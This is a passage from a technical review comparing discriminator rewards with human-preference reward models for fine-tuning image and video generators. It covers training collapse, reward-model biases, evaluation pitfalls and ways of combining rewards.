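| Averaging the generator's weights | Eight more moving videos at step 400 | Delays the decline without stopping it |
| KL penalty toward an earlier generator | Lower target scores in Adv-GRPO's control | Sensitive to its coefficient |
| Flattening the reward, as in RSA-FT | Better scores with frozen preference models | Untested with an updated discriminator |

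The best-supported approach combines retraining the discriminator with training the generator on reference data. Retraining corrects the scores for the generator's new outputs, while the reference data limit how far the generator can move before the next correction. SHIFT and CoRe both use this combination, and FAIL mixes expert images into its training batches. However, the results can only be as good as the references, as CoRe's loss of imaging quality suggests.

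The survey by Liu and colleagues describes further options, mostly for preference models. DDRL also anchors the generator to data instead of an earlier version of itself. GARDO applies an extra penalty only where the reward model is uncertain, which could help with outputs unlike those it was trained on. During Flow-GRPO training, the average probability ratio drifts below 1, so the update's clipping range, which is centred on 1, no longer works as intended. GRPO-Guard rescales the ratios to bring their average back to 1.

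### What to monitor instead of the reward

A discriminator that keeps changing can't measure progress, because its scores at different times aren't on the same scale. Suppose the generator's images average a logit of −0.5, and training raises this to −0.1. If the discriminator then retrains and gives the same images −0.6, the reward is lower than at the start, although the generator may have improved.

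A stable reward is also hard to interpret. In CoRe, the difference between reference and generated scores stays near zero. This could mean that the generated clips match the references, that both models are improving at the same rate, or that the head is too weak to tell the clips apart. The last explanation is plausible because the head scores both collections near 0.55.

A fairer method is to train a new discriminator at each checkpoint, always with the same starting weights, number of examples and amount of training. Its accuracy on unseen references and generated images can then be compared across checkpoints. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the generator's images have become harder to distinguish from the references. If the reward discriminator scores its training references much higher than unseen references, it has probably memorised some of the training references.

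Developers also need measures that don't depend on the discriminator. Kim and Sim tracked PickScore and ImageReward while training on HPSv2. This can reveal when a generator exploits one preference model, but not when it exploits a bias that all three share. Human comparisons on a fixed set of prompts and starting noise are a better check. For video, developers need to track motion and consistency separately, since a clip that freezes can score higher on consistency.

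The simplest check for bunched scores is the standard deviation within each group before normalisation. If this deviation is no larger than the variation from scoring the same image several times, the advantages are mostly noise. Li and colleagues instead use the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all scores in a group are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. The index is less suitable for logits because adding a constant to every logit changes it but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

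Measuring diversity requires comparing several outputs for the same prompt, preferably with features from a network not used in the reward. To detect cycling, developers can score new outputs with saved copies of earlier discriminators. If the scores from one of these copies repeatedly rose and fell, that would suggest the generator is returning to earlier behaviour.

These measures should also be used to decide when to stop training. In CoRe's slower run without anchors, choosing the checkpoint at step 300 instead of step 750 would have raised the VBench average from 73.42 to 83.60. The final evaluation then needs different prompts and scorers, because a checkpoint's score on the test used to select it will tend to overstate its quality.

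## Comparison with reward models trained on human preferences

Preference models and discriminators differ most in how they reward an image that is better than any reference. Suppose people rate images from 1 to 10, and they give every reference between 6 and 8, most of the generator's images between 4 and 6, and one generated image a 9. An ideal discriminator gives that image the lowest possible score because nothing like it appears among the references. A preference model that has learned what makes a 7 better than a 5 may give it the highest score.

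The same extrapolation makes preference models easy to exploit. If people usually chose the more colourful of two images, the model may give its top score to an image with far more colour than anyone wants. A preference reward can therefore push a generator beyond its training examples in both good and bad directions, while an ideal discriminator that is kept updated stops rewarding change once the generator matches the references.

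PickScore provides some evidence that a reward model trained on human preferences can improve a generator newer than most of those it learned from. Its training images came mainly from Stable Diffusion and its variants, most of them older than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore with a KL penalty to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.28, and DeQA, which estimates technical quality, rose from 4.07 to 4.22. A discriminator that treated the older images as references would have pushed the generator back towards their faults.

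### What preference data contain

Ma and colleagues list the main public datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Real images among them | Compared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv1 | 99,000 | – | 25,000 |
| ImageRewardDB | 50,000 | – | 137,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 638,000 | – | 584,000 |
| HPDv2 | 458,000 | 28,000 | 798,000 |
| MHP | 608,000 | – | 918,000 |
| HPDv3 | 1.08 million | 58,000 | 1.17 million |

The real images in HPDv2 are of low quality, so a model trained on them doesn't learn what a good photograph looks like. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues captioned filtered photographs with a vision-language model and used several generators to make images from the captions. Annotators then compared images with the same caption, including photographs against generated images. HPSv3, the preference model trained on these choices, therefore learns from the same kind of photograph that a discriminator might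 use as a reference. But a discriminator treats every photograph as a positive example, even when an annotator would choose the generated image.

The largest collection of human preferences belongs to Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which generators made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on about 5 million Arena votes covering more than 100 generators.

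### Cost and transfer to new generators

Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair they sent for annotation, so 100,000 pairs would take at least 900,000 judgments. Training HPSv3 took 48 data-centre graphics cards, whereas GAN-RM needs 500 references and a classifier with about 7 million trainable weights. This difference in effort shrinks over time, because developers can reuse a finished preference model on any generator.

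Preference models can also be useful without millions of votes. Ban and colleagues tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev using versions of their preference model trained on different numbers of votes, together with two other rewards that checked whether images followed the prompt. With the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the tuned generator beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Training on 100,000 votes gave about three-quarters of the full set's lead over an even 50%.

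However, preference models can become outdated. Ma and colleagues measured how often several models correctly predicted people's choices, a task where random guessing is right half the time.

| Preference model | Accuracy on HPDv2 | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% |

HPDv3 includes images from newer generators, which probably explains part of the drop, but it also adds good photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. HPSv3 also benefits because its training data resemble the HPDv3 test set. A discriminator trains on the current generator's output, so it doesn't fall behind newer generators, though its references can still become outdated.

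### Known biases

Preference models have different biases about colour and light. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of an image. Training one of them, BrushNet, with HPSv2 produced excessive brightness, too much detail and unnaturally vivid colours. PickScore was biased towards dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Yet when Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds, the results were over-saturated. The effect of a bias evidently depends on the generator and the method as well as the scorer.

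*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally rank images of White people highest. Optimising images of diverse people with either model made the subjects converge on White people. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are biased towards attractive faces. Several of these models started from CLIP, but *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* attributes the bias to preference training rather than to CLIP.

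In theory, an updated discriminator would counter this convergence, because it lowers the score of anything the generator makes too often. This works only if the references themselves are varied.

### How preference rewards fail, and a pairwise remedy

In *Pref-GRPO* (August 2025), Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev using Flow-GRPO, with HPSv2 as the reward model. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but the images began to collapse at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually darkened instead.

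Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward each image with its win rate against the others in its group. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, including scores on UniGenBench, their own test of how well images follow prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
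| Untuned | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rate from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

In the fourth row, turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, without changing the scorer, added 0.70 points on UniGenBench. Having a model compare the images directly added another 5.14, so most of the measured improvement came from the better judge. Still, Wang and colleagues call the switch to relative comparison the key stabilising factor, and their sample images support this, since win rates alone greatly reduced the drift towards darker images.

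Win rates can't remove a consistent bias. If the judge always chose the more colourful image, each round of training would still make the images more colourful. But the method tolerates some random error. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92.

The extra comparisons take a manageable amount of time. They increased scoring time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. A fair test of discriminators should therefore include a preference method of this kind, or at least one with a well-tuned KL penalty.

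### Adv-GRPO's human evaluation

Mao and colleagues had 12 expert evaluators compare pairs of images on quality, aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. The study used 100 prompts for each reward setting, 400 in total, and made ten comparisons between methods. The table shows the eight comparisons that involve Adv-GRPO. "Better" and "worse" mark results that the paper's text describes without giving a number.

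| Adv-GRPO variant | Compared with | Quality | Aesthetics | Agreement with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 70.0% | better | better |
| PickScore | SD3 | worse | 72.6% | – |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO with text reward | better | 85.3% | better |
| Text rendering | SD3 | – | worse | 77.6% |
| DINO | SD3 | better | 72.4% | better |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | 66.3% | 75.2% | – |
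| DINO | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 93.5% | – | – |
| DINO | Supervised fine-tuning | over 70% | over 70% | – |

The other two comparisons were between Flow-GRPO and untuned SD3. Flow-GRPO had lower quality than SD3 with the PickScore reward, and lower quality and aesthetics with the text reward.

The abstract and results section report the 70.0% win rate as a result for image quality, but the introduction reports it for aesthetics. Quality is almost certainly correct, because the results section discusses this comparison in detail and the introduction seems to combine 70.0% and 85.3% under one label. The abstract also lists 70.0% beside 72.4%, but the two figures come from different generators. The PickScore variant won 70.0% against Flow-GRPO on quality, and the DINO variant won 72.4% against SD3 on aesthetics.

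The number of judgments is also unclear. The main text reports 12,000, which fits 12 people judging 100 prompts in each of ten comparisons. The appendix describes three evaluators per question and 300 data points. The main text's count fits the percentages better, since 93.5% of 1,200 judgments per comparison is 1,122 wins, while 93.5% of 300 would be 280.5. Dropped judgments could also explain the mismatch. Under either count, judgments of the same prompt aren't independent. Counting each of the 100 prompts as one observation gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79% for the 70.0% result, so the preference for Adv-GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance.

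The PickScore variant beat Flow-GRPO on quality but was still worse than untuned SD3. Retraining PickScore as a discriminator therefore reduced but didn't eliminate the quality loss from optimising it. The DINO variant, which doesn't use PickScore, improved on SD3 in all three respects, so it is stronger evidence for discriminator rewards.

The 93.5% result partly reflects how much quality Flow-GRPO had lost. The Flow-GRPO model in that comparison was apparently trained without a KL penalty, since the paper lists a run with one separately. Human raters did not compare Adv-GRPO with Pref-GRPO or with Flow-GRPO trained with a penalty. The evaluation therefore shows that a discriminator can beat a preference reward when training on that reward has reduced quality, but not that it beats the strongest preference-based methods.

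### Tasks with a checkable answer

Neither kind of reward performs nearly as well as a rule that checks the task directly. The first row of the table shows Flow-GRPO's rule-based run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho also tested a version of the same generator that Flow-GRPO had tuned on PickScore.

| Reward | Generator | GenEval before | GenEval after |
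|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that check the objects | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Discriminator on DINO features | SD3 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Pairwise preference | FLUX.1-dev | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The discriminator and the pairwise preference model each added about 0.08, a quarter of the gain from the rules. PickScore made the result worse. The generators differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but that can't explain the much larger gain from the rules.

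Although the rule-based training used prompts from GenEval's own scripts, the generator also improved on object types and counts absent from training. Its score on new object types rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

A rule-based reward can also miss a drop in image quality. Without a KL penalty, the generator reached the same 0.95, but its DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77; with the penalty, it was 4.01. In text rendering, accuracy was almost the same with and without the penalty, but DeQA stayed at 4.06 with it and fell to 3.66 without it.

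### The case for discriminators

The argument that discriminators are the better guide starts from the claim that a preference model is a flawed approximation of what people want, and there is strong evidence for this. As Hong and colleagues point out, each of the usual rewards captures only part of image quality, and the biases in colour and faces are well documented. But a reference set is also an approximation, with biases that depend on who chose it.

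HPSv2's collapse shows that training can exploit these flaws, but not that it always will, because KL penalties and pairwise comparison both reduce the problem. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev with a reward that combined human preferences with other checks. On Arena's public leaderboard, the tuned model scored 1,202 and the original scored 1,133. On the Elo scale, a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

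Supporters of discriminators argue that updating a discriminator corrects its flaws, because images that exploit them become negative examples in the next round of training. This held in SHIFT's long runs but not in CoRe's runs without anchors. Developers can also correct a preference model by collecting votes on the tuned generator's images. This is slower and more expensive, but it uses people's judgments of the images instead of labels that only identify their source.

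The argument's last assumption is that matching the references produces images that people prefer. Chen and colleagues defend this for photographs on the grounds that people chose to take and keep them. But people don't always prefer images that look real. Ban and colleagues found that their tuned generator produced photographic images for some prompts that requested other styles. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original generator followed it, while the tuned one drifted towards photorealism. They treat this as reward hacking. A discriminator that doesn't receive the prompt and has photographs as references would directly reward that drift.

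This example also counts against preference rewards, because the drift appeared in a generator trained partly on human votes. A discriminator could penalise the drift if it received the prompt and references in the requested style. But someone would have to choose references that suit each prompt, and the better those references reflect what users want, the more human preference they contain. The argument is therefore much stronger for keeping a reward up to date than for replacing preference with realism.

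### Circular evaluation

A higher score is weak evidence that a generator has improved if the score resembles the reward used in training. RealGen's detector scores have this problem, and so does the DINO variant's rise in DINO similarity. Evaluating with a different preference model doesn't entirely solve it. In the *Pref-GRPO* tests, the generator tuned on HPSv2 scored higher than the untuned one on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, even though its images tended to be over-saturated and followed prompts less well. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar overlap between reward and metrics in their own PickScore run without a KL penalty, where the image-quality metrics did not reflect the loss of variety.

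Language models used as judges are less closely tied to these rewards, but they can disagree about whether a generator improved. Ban and colleagues tuned a second generator, Ideogram-4, with three rewards: their preference model, a check that the requested content was present, and text accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tuned generator to the original in 40.1% of comparisons, which suggests harm, while GPT-5.4 preferred it in 57.9%, which suggests a clear benefit. The judges also disagreed about which preference model worked better in the main recipe for FLUX.2-dev. Gemini gave the generator trained with the Arena model a higher win rate than the one trained with PickScore (64.2% to 58.1%), while GPT-5.4 favoured the one trained with PickScore (61.1% to 56.1%).

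Votes from real users are better evidence, but Arena's leaderboard measures the same voter preferences that Ban and colleagues' reward model learned. The leaderboard is a reasonable test if Arena voters resemble the intended users, but it would be poor evidence that illustrators or people from another culture prefer the tuned images.

### Two other rewards without preference labels

Kim and Cho's method, SOLACE, uses neither references nor a second network. The generator makes an image in latent form, the algorithm adds known noise to it, and the generator predicts that noise. The reward is high when the prediction error is low:

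$$R = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

$\mathcal T$ is a set of noise levels, and $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the squared error at level $t$, averaged over eight noise samples. Halving the error at every level raises the reward by 0.69. Kim and Cho call this reward self-confidence and expect it to be higher for realistic images that fit the prompt, because the generator learned to denoise such images.

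On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SOLACE raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. PickScore barely changed, from 22.34 to 22.41, and HPSv2.1 fell slightly, from 0.279 to 0.278. Participants in a 40-person study still preferred the tuned images for both appearance and agreement with the prompt. A generator can exploit the reward by producing blank images, because any texture in them must be added noise, which makes the noise easy to predict. When Kim and Cho trained on more than the last 60% of denoising steps, the generator collapsed into producing textureless images.

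*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes a video generator with a frozen vision-language model as the critic. A language model turns each caption into yes-or-no questions about content, physics and visual quality. For the physics and visual quality questions, the critic compares the generated clip with a real clip of the same scene. Gradients passed back through the critic update the generator to raise the probability of the reference answers, each of which includes a short explanation.

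This method raised Wan2.1-1.3B's total score on the VBench-2.0 benchmark from 52.99 to 55.38. Training with the preference models VideoAlign and PickScore gave totals of 53.55 and 49.62. The benchmark's diversity score rose from 58.6 to 64.4, while PickScore training cut it to 29.5. In 9,600 human judgments of how well the output matched the prompt, the tuned generator won 29%, lost 17% and tied the rest. CoRe's discriminator improved the same generator by 1.7 points on this benchmark, but CoRe reports an untuned score of 56.3. The two untuned scores differ by more than either method's gain, so the results don't show which reward is better.

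Diffusion-DRF needs reference clips instead of preference labels. When the matching real clips were removed or replaced with clips from other captions, the gain fell within the normal variation between runs. The generator can also still exploit a frozen critic, and training collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Diffusion-DRF's advantage over an ordinary discriminator is that its questions come from the prompt. SOLACE is easier to set up than either because it needs only prompts, but it can't teach the generator anything beyond what the generator learned in its own training.

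### When to combine rewards

Combining rewards makes sense when each one measures something that the other misses. Ban and colleagues' results for FLUX.2-dev with the Arena preference model, judged by Gemini, are a clear example:

| Reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| Both, with a penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% |

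The penalty applied only when the prompt called for strict adherence. Applying it to every prompt lowered the win rate to 60.5%, partly because it removed harmless background detail.

How they are combined also matters. Ban and colleagues built detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism. Adding a reward for passing these checks gave a win rate of 52.6%, while using them as a veto gave 63.5%. Under the veto, an image with a detected fault loses any positive preference reward, so a normalised score of 1.2 becomes 0 but a score of −0.5 stays the same. A clean image gets no extra reward, so the generator has no incentive to maximise the detector scores. But the veto did no better than leaving the detectors out. The improvement came from averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto, which raised the win rate to 66.0%.

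Training on a second reward can also undo gains on the first. Kim and Cho applied SOLACE to a generator already tuned on PickScore. GenEval recovered from 0.54 to 0.77, but PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, losing two-thirds of its earlier gain. They describe the loss as mild. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the high PickScore reflected better images.

An image-only discriminator is best combined with a reward that measures how well the image matches the prompt. Combining several preference models can also help if their biases differ. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) got its best inpainting results by averaging the choices of several models, which plausibly balanced HPSv2's bias towards bright images against PickScore's bias towards dim ones. HPS and ImageReward are both biased towards White subjects, so averaging them would not remove that bias.
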